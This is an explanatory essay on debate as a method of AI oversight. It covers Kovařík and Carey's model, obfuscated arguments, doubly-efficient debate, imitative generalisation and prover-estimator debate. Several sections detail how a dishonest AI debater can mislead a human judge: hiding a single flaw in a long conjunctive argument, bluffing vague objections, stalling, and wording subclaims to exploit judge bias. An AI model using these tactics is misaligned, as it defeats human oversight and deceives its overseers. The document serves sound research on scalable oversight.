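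The philosopher Basil Mitchell made a similar claim about arguments for and against religion in *The Justification of Religious Belief* (1973). He thought both sides had wrongly assumed that each traditional proof must succeed or fail on its own, when the proofs' real purpose was to form part of a cumulative case. Time's *Modernizing the Case for God* gives his image for such a case, a "many-stranded rope of reason". Dulley's *Philosophy and Religion*, a review of Mitchell's book and three others, explains Mitchell's comparison with literary criticism. A critic starts from an insight into one passage and tests it by how easily the rest of the work fits. Opponents point to passages that do not fit, but they must also offer their own readings, which face the same test.

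By Dulley's account, Mitchell admitted that literary and historical arguments could plausibly be put into a formal pattern, but he saw the replacement of Newtonian physics as a harder case. Such a large change also alters how scientists describe the evidence, so no single experiment settles it. Scientists judge the rival systems by standards such as consistency, simplicity and explanatory power, which Mitchell thought people learn to apply through apprenticeship rather than from rules. If he is right, an abductive argument of this size involves a good deal of trained judgement, and the two sides may not agree on how to word the leaves.

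Dulley objected that Mitchell had understated a difficulty specific to religion. Human understanding of a transcendent God must be limited, so the believer can at best offer an account that explains why it is incomplete. A dishonest debater could use such an account on any subject to explain away every gap an opponent finds.

Courts also have to choose between judging parts and judging wholes, which can decide a case. Suppose a claimant must show that a driver was careless and that the collision caused an injury. The jury gives each claim a 70 per cent probability and treats the two as independent. If it judges them separately, both are more likely than not, and the claimant wins. But the probability that both are true is only 49 per cent, so the claimant narrowly loses if the jury judges them together. A jury could instead compare complete accounts. It would then set that 49 per cent against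 21 per cent for a careless driver and an injury with some other cause, 21 per cent for a careful driver who did cause the injury, and 9 per cent for neither. The claimant's account is more than twice as probable as any other. Scholars of evidence disagree about which comparison a court should make. The defence does best if it never has to choose among its three accounts, which together reach 51 per cent. The dishonest program in the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits had the same advantage when it did not have to commit to a false digit.

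### When only one side has to show its evidence

So far the honest side has suffered because judges find some things hard to assess, but it can also lose when the judge reasons perfectly about everything it sees. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) analyses a model in which this happens. The world is a list of features, each with a value, and the answer to the question depends on some of them. Both debaters know every feature. After giving their answers, they take turns revealing one feature at a time, with N turns each. The judge can check each revealed feature, so neither debater gains by lying about one. After each turn the judge updates its belief by Bayes' rule, but it ignores the fact that the debaters chose what to show. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins.

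One group of questions in the model is unfair to the honest side. Suppose each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the question is whether the first K features are all 1. If they are, the honest debater has to reveal all K to prove it. The opponent, who answers no, only has to avoid revealing any of them, so it can spend its turns on irrelevant features. If K is ten, the judge gives the true answer a probability of about 3 per cent after seeing five of the features and 50 per cent after seeing nine. If each debater has nine turns, the judge ends the debate at 50 per cent, even though the honest debater has made nine true and relevant points and the opponent has made no relevant ones.

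Kovařík and Carey prove that the true answer wins whenever it depends on no more than N features, because either debater can then reveal them all without help. If it depends on even one more, the error can be as large as the scale allows in the least favourable world, and for some questions it is half the scale on average. Their example is whether the number of 1s among the features is odd or even. Any feature still hidden could flip the answer, so the judge stays at 50 per cent until it has seen every one. Single letters of Peirce's cipher each help a little, but single features here don't help at all. Both debaters then do best by answering "50 per cent", which is wrong in every possible world.

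A debater in the model can also stall by revealing a feature that looks like a serious problem. The judge's belief then collapses until the honest side uses a turn to reveal the equally unlikely feature that fixes the problem. In a stronger version, the honest side needs several turns to answer one such problem. The engineer would recognise this from design reviews, where someone can raise a doubt in a sentence that takes her a page to answer.

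Kovařík and Carey get better results when the features are independent pieces of evidence. They take the logarithm of the odds, so that evidence adds up instead of multiplying, and each debater's best strategy is to present its strongest evidence. The judge's error is the difference between the total weights of evidence that the two sides leave out. Suppose the engineer's ten reasons face two serious objections, each of which cuts the odds to a quarter. If the judge hears all the evidence, the odds that the design is sound are 3.2 to 1, or 76 per cent. With two turns each, the opponent presents both objections and the engineer presents two of her ten reasons, and the judge ends at about 1 per cent. The judge reaches 9 per cent with five turns each, and 76 per cent only with ten. A short debate favours the side whose case is concentrated in a few strong points, whether or not that side is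 right.

Short debates work well if a few features carry most of the weight. In another version of the model, each turn reveals one binary digit of a feature, and each feature can account for at most half as much of the variation in the answer as the one before it. Kovařík and Carey show that the error is then at most a sixteenth of the full range after sixteen turns each, and at most a thirty-second after twenty-five. An expert with one excellent reason and a few minor ones has a case like this, unlike the engineer, whose ten reasons carry equal weight.

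Debaters in the model can reveal features but cannot make a summary claim and challenge the opponent to refute it, a move that Irving and colleagues relied on. Kovařík and Carey regard such claims as critical to the success of debate and left them for later work. Such claims would remove the unfairness in the question about K features. The honest debater would say that all of them are 1, and the opponent would have to name one that is 0 and could not. This works because both debaters in the model know every feature, so an opponent's failure to name an exception shows that there is none. When neither debater knows whether a particular step is sound, the judge can infer much less from the opponent's failure to object.

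## The view that a judge cannot tell the two cases apart

Suppose the coder and the engineer each divide their case into 1,024 steps, all of which must be true. One of the coder's steps is false, so the program will fail, but neither debater knows which one. All of the engineer's steps are true, and her design will work. Each of them faces an opponent who says there is an error somewhere but cannot say where. The coder's opponent is being honest, while the engineer's is bluffing.

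| | The coder's broken program | The engineer's good design |
|---|---|---|
| Side defending the claim | dishonest | honest |
| Opponent's objection | "there is an error somewhere" | "there is an error somewhere" |
| False steps out of 1,024 | 1 | 0 |
| Result of checking one random step | correct 1,023 times in 1,024 | always correct |
| Chance that 20 random checks find no error | 98% | 100% |

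Barnes and Christiano argue that a judge in this position has almost no evidence for telling the two cases apart. In both debates, one side says that the risk of an error is low enough to trust the argument, and the other says that it is too high. Asking for numbers does not help, because the engineer's opponent can copy the honest reviewer's estimate that each step has about a 0.1 per cent chance of being false. If the judge starts out thinking the two situations equally likely and then finds 20 steps correct, the probability that the argument is sound rises from 50 per cent to 50.5 per cent. It reaches 90 per cent only after 911 correct steps. A judge who could check that many steps would not need the debate, because both sides could write out their whole arguments and a model trained to imitate a human checker could check them.

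The dishonest side can make the same objection to a mathematical proof. In the RSA-2048 example, the honest debater defends its test with a lemma (an intermediate result) and the claim that, given the lemma, the test always identifies composite numbers correctly. The dishonest debater can reply that at least one of these is wrong but it doesn't know which. The honest debater has to say the same about its opponent's two claims about prime factors. Barnes and Christiano accept that this reply might not fool a judge here. The proof is fairly short, and Barnes told Filan that a mistake in it would obviously be easier to find than the factors. Barnes and Christiano rely more on their physics arguments, where they found no such contrast between the honest and dishonest sides.

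The symmetry also requires that the honest debater cannot persuade the judge that an opponent would have found a flaw if there were one. The debater may fail because that claim is false, because they don't know whether it is true, or because they know it only from having seen many similar arguments and cannot pass that experience on.

### Warning signs that honest arguments share

A judge who rejected every long, conjunctive argument would reject honest arguments as well as obfuscated ones. The honest trees for the physics puzzles were long and fairly conjunctive, and the two that Barnes and Christiano drew would each have exceeded a 25-node limit when less than half finished. Careful scrutiny does not guarantee that a judge will find a flaw either, since mathematicians have sometimes believed a faulty proof for years.

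A judge also cannot tell the two cases apart by checking whether an argument gives the debater's real reasons. The coder does not believe the conclusion and picked the claim about the cache because it was useful. But the engineer's step-by-step argument does not match her real reasons either, and a rule requiring real reasons would leave her with nothing to present.

People who know the subject may do better. Barnes told Filan that an argument in a debate about mechanics might look "a bit fishy" to her if it avoided energy, because energy arguments are generally simpler. In quantum physics she would have no idea which lines of argument were reasonable. Judges are in that position in any debate about a subject they don't understand. According to one reply to Barnes and Christiano's post, an obfuscated argument only has to look normal to the judge. The honest debater may see that something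 is odd about the argument, but be unable to give any reason except its own experience of solving physics problems.

### Small arguments and robust ones

If neither debater can show the judge where an error is, the judge has to check steps at random. Random checks are informative if the argument has few steps, or if it is robust, meaning that its conclusion holds unless many of its steps are false. The table gives the number of steps a judge must check and find correct to go from 50 to 90 per cent confidence that the argument is sound. It assumes that a sound argument has no false steps and that an unsound one has just enough false steps to make it fail.

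| Steps in the argument | False steps needed to make it fail | Correct checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 18 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 911 |
| 1,024 | 103 | 21 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 888,889 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 21 |

The length of a robust argument hardly affects how much checking it needs. If a tenth of the steps must be false before the conclusion fails, an argument with a million steps takes no more checking than one with a thousand. A real argument of this kind would probably contain a few mistakes even if its conclusion were true, so the judge could not reject it for a single mistake and would have to estimate how common mistakes were. If 1 per cent of the steps are false in a sound argument and 10 per cent in an unsound one, a hundred random checks will turn up about one false step in the sound argument and about ten in the unsound one, which is usually enough to tell them apart.

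Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust a debate only when the argument is small or robust in this sense. They also believe that many important decisions need arguments that are neither. They don't list such decisions or estimate how many there are, so this belief has much less support than the arithmetic.

### What ideal debaters could prove

Barnes and Christiano also state the conclusion in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them or to check an answer. The theory mainly distinguishes polynomial growth, where the resources needed grow like a fixed power of the question's size n, from exponential growth, where they grow like 2^n. For a question of size 100, n² is 10,000, while 2^n is about 10^30, far more steps than any computer could carry out.

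PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving them takes exponential time. One example is deciding which player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. Irving and colleagues showed in 2018 that a judge with only polynomial time can get the right answer to any problem in PSPACE by watching two ideal debaters use recursion.

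NEXP is the class of problems for which a correct "yes" has a proof checkable in exponential time. It includes all of PSPACE, and its proofs may be exponentially long. Barnes and Christiano extended debate to NEXP with cross-examination, in which separate copies of a debater answer questions about the proof. The copies are unlikely to give matching answers about such a long proof unless they all work from one consistent version of it.

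Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano never expected to have such debaters, but had hoped a trained model's concepts would let it work through a huge argument without writing it all out. They now call this hope overly optimistic. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA.

MA stands for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin, who is untrusted, supplies a proof of polynomial length, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time, using random choices and accepting a small risk of error. Barnes told Filan that debate reduces to something like this if the honest debater can only guess which branch of a conjunctive argument to choose, because a random number generator could then replace that debater. One system would present an argument and a judge would inspect random parts of it.

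Barnes and Christiano saw two ways to handle the decisions that this excludes. Researchers could look for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably find flaws, or for a way to trust what a model has learned from data without verifying it in every debate.

### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) studies one such restricted class. It covers tasks, such as drafting a law, in which a person could judge any single step but there are far too many steps to read. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later post about the same work, gives the example of Robert Moses, who never held elected office in New York but wrote laws that gave him great power without the legislators who passed them noticing. A human lawyer would have to read every line of every draft to catch a model doing this.

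In its simplest form, the protocol has three steps:

1. One debater carries out the task and writes down every step in a form that a person could judge.
2. The opponent reads this transcript and names one step that it says is wrong.
3. The judge looks only at that step and the parts of the transcript it depends on. If the step is correct, the first debater wins, and otherwise the opponent wins.

If the task takes T steps, the honest debater needs roughly T log T computing time, and the number of human judgements does not depend on T. For a transcript of a million steps, the honest debater would do on the order of 20 million steps of work, and the judge would look at one place in the transcript. This holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

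The honest debater can find the flaw here because it has time to check the whole transcript. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that both debaters can accurately predict what a person would say about any single step, so the honest debater can go through all million steps and show the judge the flawed one. The flaw can be anywhere, and the dishonest debater doesn't need to know where it is.

People disagree about many judgements, so one version of the protocol treats a human judgement as a random draw from the answers different people would give. For example, a model might be reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, with instructions to leave out studies with clear flaws in their methods. It estimates that 75 per cent of people would find such a flaw in a particular study. If the opponent disputes this, raters look at the study, and the model loses if their answers are too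 far from 75 per cent.

This version works only if small errors in such figures cannot build up into a large error in the final answer. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the transcript, but it does grow with the square of K, a bound on how much the task can magnify those errors. With K equal to 1, the published protocol allows an error of at most 1 in 600 in the figure for a disputed step, and measuring the figure that precisely takes about 20 million judgements. Constants in such proofs are often much larger than they need to be, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues were not trying to make them practical. The honest side also has only a 60 per cent chance of winning each run. Taking the majority of 101 independent runs would raise this to about 98 per cent.

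A bigger problem is that someone has to produce the full transcript. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that anything an AI system computes should have a version with steps a person can judge, since human judgement is also a kind of computation, but that version may be far longer than the one the system uses. If an answer rests on a rule of thumb learned in training, the transcript could be as long as the training data.

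Recursion shortens a debate by expanding only the disputed step of an argument, but this fails when the opponent can't tell which step is wrong. Suppose a model's answer takes 1,000 steps that only another model can follow, and each expands into 1,000 steps that a person can judge, so a full transcript has a million steps. With recursion, the first debater writes the 1,000 short steps, the opponent picks one, and the first debater expands it, for a total of 2,000 steps. But some of the short steps may be questions that neither model can answer. A dishonest debater can answer them anyway and get exactly one wrong, and the opponent then has to expand all 1,000 steps to find the mistake, which again takes a million steps. Doubly-efficient debate works only for arguments small enough to write out and search, so it avoids obfuscated arguments without refuting the small-or-robust conclusion.

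*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes one attempt to recover the saving, which would give the judge a way to tell a debater who can answer such questions from one who is only pretending. In the factoring example, the opponent secretly chooses two large primes, multiplies them and gives the product to a copy of the dishonest debater that has not seen the debate. If the copy claims that no interval contains a factor, the opponent reveals one of the primes to show that the claim is false. This test needs problems that the opponent can solve and that look exactly like those in the debate, and for some problems no one knows how to make them. A debater can also reply "I don't know" to the test problem. The judge could count that against the debater only if there were a reason to think that the test problem and the original are equally hard, and the protocol does not yet include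 one.

### Knowledge that comes from data

Doubly-efficient debate does not help with the engineer's trained judgement, because that judgement never existed as a transcript. Barnes told Filan that supervising this kind of knowledge would take a completely different approach rather than a change to the rules of debate.

Barnes was referring to imitative generalisation, which *Learning the prior* (Christiano, 2020) proposed under the name in its title. An ordinary neural network learns from past examples and then has to generalise to new questions. Many rules may fit the examples, and the training method determines which one the network learns. In the example Barnes gave Filan, every husky in a set of dog photographs is standing in snow. A network might learn to label any picture with a lot of white in it as a husky, and then fail to recognise a husky on grass. People would rarely make this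 mistake, even if they knew nothing about breeds, because they expect a dog's breed to depend on the dog rather than the background.

A prior is what someone considers likely before looking at the data. Imitative generalisation replaces the network's implicit prior with a human one:

1. Researchers collect past questions with known answers and a set of new questions without answers.
2. A search procedure proposes a text Z containing background assumptions, rules of thumb and estimates.
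3. People say how plausible Z is without looking at the past answers.
4. People take Z as given and say how likely it makes each past answer, considering one question at a time.
5. The search looks for the Z with the highest combined score, log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z), where x is a past question and y its answer.
6. People use the best Z to answer a random sample of the new questions, and a model learns to imitate their answers and handles the rest.

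Models also learn to imitate the judgements in steps 3 and 4, so people do not have to make millions of them. The final model only has to generalise to questions from the same pool as its training examples, because people have already used Z to generalise from the old questions to the new ones.

For the dogs, Z would be a guide to identifying breeds. Suppose people consider the description "large, fluffy and wolf-like" a thousand times more plausible than "a picture with snow in it". If both help them label the 200 past huskies equally well, the first description scores a thousand times higher. But if people using the snow rule give the correct label a probability of 99 per cent for each photograph, and people using the other description give it only 95, the snow rule gains a factor of about 3,800 over the 200 photographs, which outweighs the human prior. The method therefore depends on finding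 a sensible Z that fits the data about as well as less sensible ones do. Barnes mentioned an extreme example of a less sensible Z, an instruction to copy the output of a large neural network. It would fit the data very well, but people following it would again be trusting a network they do not understand.

In a debate, a statement in Z could serve as a leaf. If the debaters disagree about whether to approach a physics problem through energy or forces, they can consult Z's statement on which approach gives correct answers more often, without going back through past problems. Z might also record how much more often sound designs have a simple core, so the engineer would no longer have to defend a figure she had never worked out.

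A text containing everything a large model knows would be too long for anyone to read. Christiano suggested that two models could debate what Z implies about a question, quoting small parts of it, and that Z might exist only as the output of another model that could produce any part on request. Debate would then have to handle a very large object again. In a later comment, Christiano wrote that he had moved away from the idea of a Z much larger than the network, and the person he was replying to took obfuscated arguments to be part of the reason. By that time, Christiano thought Z might have to look much like the weights of a neural network, in a form that people could use to reason. Finding such a form is close to the general problem of interpretability, working out what a network has learned from its internal structure.

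Imitative generalisation remains a research idea. Barnes told Filan that the direction seemed right, but that they had nothing in mind that seemed like it would actually work. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later review, says that more than just some details still needed working out. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still lists it as a possible way to learn what a model knows, citing the original proposals from 2020 and 2021.

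### Does the conclusion follow?

Part of the view follows from its assumptions. It assumes that every step of the argument has to hold, that there is a single error, and that neither debater has any information about where it is. Under those assumptions, the judge can do no better than check steps until the error turns up, and no change to the rules of debate can reveal where it is. To avoid this conclusion, a protocol has to violate one of the assumptions or change what the honest side must show to win.

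How often the assumptions hold is less clear. Barnes told Filan that her team had become convinced enough to move on to other work, but she wanted someone to test whether people can distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones. She also thought that if human debaters failed to produce convincing obfuscated arguments, this would not settle much, because people don't normally argue this way and trained models might become much better at it.

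Barnes and Christiano make their main claim cautiously, saying that they "can't see a way" to distinguish the two cases and know of no obvious one. They considered a few possible signs of obfuscation and found that honest arguments shared them, but a sign no one has thought of, or a combination of weak signs, might still distinguish the two. If 60 per cent of honest arguments and 20 per cent of obfuscated ones had some feature, for example, a judge who knew this could treat the feature as evidence of honesty, though nobody has measured such frequencies.

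The reduction to MA is also incomplete. Barnes told Filan that it was fairly straightforward for purely conjunctive arguments, but that she was not sure they had it right when some steps offer alternatives. Suppose five of the ten levels in the coder's tree work as before, and at each of the other five the coder gives two separate arguments for each claim, either of which would be enough. Both arguments for a false claim must fail, so if the top claim is false, the minimum number of false leaves doubles at each of those five levels. At least 32 of the 1,024 leaves are then false, and 20 random checks find one about 47 per cent of the time, up from 2 per cent. A judge could ask for arguments in this form, though an honest debater might not always have a second argument to give.

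A comment below *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests that obfuscation may be possible only in situations people can learn to recognise. The dishonest debater has to spread a small probability of error over many leaves of the argument. This is easy when the leaves are intervals that might contain a prime factor, but on other subjects it may be difficult, and people may be able to recognise that it is. The commenter proposed trying to build an obfuscated argument against a primality test to see what obstacles arise.

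According to a reply to this comment, weak obfuscation is probably common but differs from the factoring case. When someone claims to have found the best available design, for example, a critic with more time may find a better one. The judge could give one side more computing power, then the other, and see whether the result changes. If the coder wins only when the reviewer has less computing power, the coder's argument is suspect. This test does not work for factoring, because a debater with ten times the computing power would still be far from finding a factor. Whether it would work for the coder's program depends on how much extra searching it would take to find the fault. Barnes and Christiano did not measure this for their physics arguments.

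## The view that the honest side need not find the flaw

Under ordinary recursion, the reviewer of the broken program has to choose a faulty module without knowing which one is faulty. In prover-estimator debate, the reviewer instead estimates how likely each module is to work, and the coder has to find a wrong estimate and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither debater can locate the fault, the coder cannot do this reliably and gains almost nothing by defending the program.

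*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) described the protocol in its first preprint. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the paper in July 2026, adding Chen, Li and Xun as authors. The correction kept the basic design but changed the definition of a stable argument and the bounds in the main theorem.

### How a round works

The prover states an answer and divides it into subclaims. The estimator only assigns probabilities to the subclaims, so it never has to argue for an answer of its own. The prover also chooses which subclaim to debate next, a choice that earlier protocols left to its opponent. Either player may be dishonest. The coder is a dishonest prover facing an honest estimator, while the engineer with the good design is an honest prover facing a dishonest estimator who bluffs.

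The prover opens by answering the question yes or no, and the estimator gives the probability that the true answer is yes. A random draw turns this probability into a yes or a no, and the prover earns a small reward if the draw matches its answer. Each round then has five steps:

1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. The prover divides the claim into q subclaims, which a rule such as "and" combines.
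3. The estimator gives a joint distribution over the answers, meaning a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The rule turns this distribution into a new probability for the current claim. If the new figure differs from the old one in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses in proportion.
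5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the estimator's probability for it becomes the figure in dispute.

The estimator's reward is always the opposite of the prover's. In step 4, the protocol randomly draws one combination of answers from the estimator's distribution and applies the rule to it, so on average the prover gains or loses the difference between the two figures.

When the debate reaches a leaf, the judge rules on it, and the ruling takes the place of the new probability. The leaf concerns a small piece of the evidence for the prover's case. As in cross-examination, a copy of the prover that has not seen the debate supplies that piece.

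Suppose the estimator gives a 70 per cent probability to the claim that the program's cache behaves correctly under load. The coder says this is too low and splits the claim into two parts, one about reading from the cache and one about writing to it. If the estimator now gives an 80 per cent probability that both parts are true, its two figures differ by 10 points in the direction the coder predicted, and the coder gains. If it gives 60 per cent, the coder loses the same amount. The judge has not yet looked at the cache, and neither debater has had to say whether it works.

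### An objection that names no step

The broken program has forty modules, exactly one of which is faulty, and neither debater knows which. An honest estimator can give the program a 0 per cent chance of working and each module a 97.5 per cent chance. These figures are consistent because the estimator gives each module a 1 in 40 chance of being the only faulty one.

The coder now has to pick a module and say whether the estimator's figure is too low or too high. Because most modules work, "too low" is right 39 times in 40, and the coder gains 2.5 points each time. The other time, it picks the faulty module and loses 97.5 points, which cancels those gains. Choosing "too high" also averages zero.

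If the coder divides the chosen module into forty parts and hides the error in the same way, the estimator again divides the probability of an error equally among them. The module had a 1 in 40 chance of being faulty, so each part has a 1 in 1,600 chance. If the part the coder picks is sound, the estimator is off by about 0.06 of a percentage point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that with q subclaims per division, the estimator is off by about 1/q after one division and 1/q² after two.

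The debate still ends at a true leaf 1,599 times in 1,600, as it did under ordinary recursion. But the coder no longer wins simply because the judge confirms the leaf. Its reward now depends on how far the estimator's prediction was from the judge's ruling. The coder also gets no opening reward, because it answered that the program works and the estimator had assigned that answer zero probability. With an estimator this good, the opening reward is the only lasting difference between answering truthfully and lying.

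The estimator can now legitimately object that "there is an error somewhere" by giving a low probability to the whole and high probabilities to the parts. This commits it to definite numbers, and it loses points if they are unjustified. If the estimator attributed all the risk of a fault to module 7 without good reason, the coder would usually find that module sound and gain up to 100 points. If both debaters had seen thorough tests of module 7 and the estimator still gave it the same 2.5 per cent chance of a fault as the other modules, the coder could gain 2.5 points in every such debate.

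The same answer works against the dishonest argument about RSA-2048. The estimator rules out both of the prover's claims about prime factors being true, but gives the two claims equal probabilities. The prover could gain only if it had better information than the estimator about where the factors lie.

### Why an honest prover still gets paid

A dishonest estimator can also use vague doubt, so the protocol needs to reward a prover who is telling the truth. It does this by raising the stakes each round. An estimator that gives a true answer a low probability must eventually become truthful, or the judge will contradict it at the leaf. Whenever this happens, an honest prover receives a reward large enough to outweigh its earlier losses.

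How fast the stakes must rise depends on the argument's stability, written ρ. Suppose the estimator's probability for every subclaim is within ε of the correct value, which is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false. The argument is ρ-stable if the probability of its conclusion must then be within ρ × ε of the correct value, whatever joint distribution the estimator uses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to sensitivity analysis in a scientific meta-analysis, where researchers leave out each study in turn to see how much the overall result changes.

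Two true claims joined by "and" have a ρ of 2. The estimator's most damaging possible output is that exactly one of them is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. That output is off by 50 percentage points on each claim and by 100 on the conclusion.

Suppose a true answer is divided into two subclaims joined by "and", each subclaim is divided in the same way, and the stakes double at each stage. The estimator gives the answer a probability of 40 per cent, and the prover says that this is too low. The estimator responds that exactly one of the two subclaims is false, which lowers the answer's probability to 0, so the prover loses this round. But both subclaims are true and now stand at 50 per cent, so the prover continues with one of them and again says "too low". The estimator can now admit that this subclaim is true, or claim that exactly one of its own two subclaims is false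 and wait for the judge.

| Stage | Stake | Prover's gain if the estimator admits the truth | Prover's gain if it lies until the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening answer | 1/8 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| First division | 1/4 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Second division | 1/2 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Judge's ruling | 1 | 0 | +0.50 |
| Total | | **0.20** | **0.20** |

The totals are equal because the stake doubles each time the estimator halves its error by passing it down to a subclaim, and halving is the fastest this argument allows the error to shrink. The honest prover's payoff is lowest when the estimator is accurate from the start, and even then the prover collects the opening reward of 1/8.

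### The theorem

The main theorem gives one bound for an honest prover and another for any prover. Here, d is the number of levels of division, n is the length of the question, V is the prover's total payoff and η is a small margin of error.

- Completeness: if the honest prover has a ρ-stable argument and can answer every subclaim in it correctly, its expected payoff E[V] is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however powerful the estimator is.
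- Soundness: for every prover A there is an estimator that keeps A's average payoff to at most P(A answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η. This estimator is a circuit of size O(q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η²), and it can consult A at each of its gates.

The two debaters have similar computing power in the sense that the estimator needs only a limited number of calls to the prover, rather than the vast computation that finding the flaw might take.

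Completeness requires more than a stable argument. If the engineer cannot answer step 23 of the version she wrote for the judge, the theorem gives her no guarantee, even if the argument would still hold with a mistake at that step.

Suppose an argument has six levels, with each claim splitting into ten subclaims, so that it has a million leaves, and is robust enough for ρ to be 2. An honest prover can then expect a reward of at least 1/128, or about 0.0078. A prover that answers correctly 90 per cent of the time can be held to η plus nine-tenths of that reward. The difference between 1/128 and nine-tenths of it is about 0.00078, so η has to be smaller than this for the honest prover to earn a higher reward.

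This is a small difference, but an opponent that picks subclaims at random would succeed only once in a million debates, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that such rare successes provide almost no training signal. If ρ were 10, though, the guaranteed payoff would be one ten-millionth, and the protocol would lose its advantage over guessing.

The estimator's size is less encouraging. With η at 0.00078, the formula gives about 6 × 10^17 gates for each bit of the question, before any constant hidden by the O. Most of this comes from 2^(3q), which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The estimator in the proof stores a separate probability for every combination of answers, and ten subclaims have 1,024 combinations. The theorem treats q as fixed, so the estimator's size grows only modestly as questions get longer, but the result is far from showing how to build a practical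 system. A trained network might represent the same probabilities with far fewer gates, because the bound establishes only that a circuit of this size is enough.

The theorem constructs an estimator for a prover whose strategy is already fixed, so a prover that later changes its strategy might find weaknesses in that estimator. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend training towards a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player (here the prover) commits to a strategy and the other responds as well as it can. In such an equilibrium, the prover does best by answering nearly all questions correctly, provided that the questions have stable arguments it can answer.

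### Probabilities the prover cannot tell from the truth

The soundness proof requires that the estimator can give probabilities that the prover cannot tell from the truth, a property called indistinguishability. This is much weaker than requiring the estimator to know which subclaims are true.

A weather forecaster might give a 30 per cent chance of rain every day in a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days. Someone who bets against these forecasts at matching odds gains nothing on average. But if it rains on 60 per cent of Mondays, anyone who has noticed can make money by betting on rain on Mondays. The forecaster can prevent this by saying 60 per cent on Mondays and less on other days, without knowing which Mondays will be wet.

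In a debate, a test takes the question, the estimator's probabilities and a set of answers to the subclaims, and returns a number. The answers may be the true ones, or ones drawn at random from the estimator's distribution. The estimator's probabilities are indistinguishable from the truth if, for every test f that the prover could cheaply carry out,

|E[f(x, true answers, probabilities)] − E[f(x, random answers, probabilities)]| < δ.

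Here x is the question and δ is a small number. The prover's reward in each round is a test of this kind. If the prover could regularly identify which of the estimator's figures were too low, that ability would distinguish the true answers from the random ones. So if the estimator passes every test, the prover can gain almost nothing after the opening.

The proof constructs the estimator the same way the forecaster improved its forecasts. It starts by giving every combination of answers the same probability and looks for a test the prover could profit from. It then changes the probabilities slightly to reduce that profit, and repeats the search. Known results about online gradient descent, a method of reducing an error through small adjustments, limit how many changes it needs before no profitable test is left. Each change adds a few gates to the estimator, so the finished circuit stays within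 the bound.

Nobody can run this procedure, because every adjustment requires the true answers to the subclaims, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues note would take exponential time to compute. They proved that a good estimator of limited size exists, but not that training would find it. A model in training would have to learn suitable probabilities from the outcomes of its debates, in which the judge sees only single leaves. In a comment on the 2025 post, Pfau asked whether proving only that small estimators exist was too weak a result to matter in practice. Guan and Hou (2026) report in *When Debate Fails* that players they trained on this game settled into degenerate strategies.

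Indistinguishability is also an average over many questions. Suppose a model has to assess 1,000 programs, of which 300 fail, and neither debater has any information about which ones. An estimator that gives every program a 70 per cent chance of working is off by 30 points on the good ones and 70 on the bad ones, but the prover cannot exploit these errors because it cannot tell the two groups apart. The theorem therefore shows that total payoffs over questions like those in training favour a prover that answers correctly. It doesn't guarantee that the judge can pick the right side in a particular debate, and it doesn't protect against a few serious errors if they are too rare to affect the total.

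### What the estimator has to know

A reader of the 2025 post asked what happens when the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator does not. In the example of the broken program, a coder that planted the flaw in module 12 could pick any other module, say that the estimator's 97.5 per cent is too low, and be right every time. Spreading the doubt evenly works only if the prover is as uncertain as the estimator about where the flaw is.

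Irving replied that the protocol assumes both players have the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would. In the theorem, the estimator can consult the prover's strategy. In practice, he suggested, it could have access to the prover's reasoning or to the information the prover was given. If the prover were a stronger or very different model, he expected that it could steer through arguments in ways the estimator could not defend against. The protocol therefore depends on neither player knowing where the error is, which is also what makes obfuscated arguments possible. A dishonest prover that knows where the error is poses a greater threat than one that knows no more than the estimator. Two copies of a model may be equally ignorant, but a copy that has spent a long time writing a program may know things about it that the other does not.

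Charlie Steiner, another commenter, raised a different problem when he asked what would happen if people tended to accept positive-sounding claims and reject negative-sounding ones. A judge with this bias might accept that a system handles 99 per cent of requests but reject the claim that it loses 1 per cent of them. An honest estimator that sticks to the facts will lose when the judge rules wrongly on one of these claims. If it predicts the biased rulings instead, its probabilities will contradict each other, which the prover can exploit. Since the prover writes the subclaims and chooses between them, it can look for wordings that create such contradictions.

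Irving accepted that this is a serious issue. He separated two questions: whether the full argument would give a safe result if people judged every leaf, and whether training on short debates reproduces that result. Prover-estimator debate addresses the second question. If people's judgements are biased throughout the tree, an estimator that predicts them perfectly may still lead to a bad answer. He thought other protocols might withstand some kinds of systematic error.

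### The 2026 correction

In the 2025 preprint, the estimator went through the subclaims in order and gave each one a conditional probability, the chance that it is true given the answers already drawn for earlier subclaims. The corrected paper defines stability using each subclaim's marginal probability, the chance that it is true without conditioning on the other answers.

The difference is large when the estimator treats errors as related. Suppose a conclusion joins ten true claims with "and". If the estimator gives each claim an independent 90 per cent chance of being true, the conclusion has a 35 per cent chance (0.9^10). But the estimator can instead assign all its probability to cases where exactly one claim is false, with each claim equally likely to be the false one. Each claim still has a 90 per cent chance of being true, but the conclusion now has a probability of 0.

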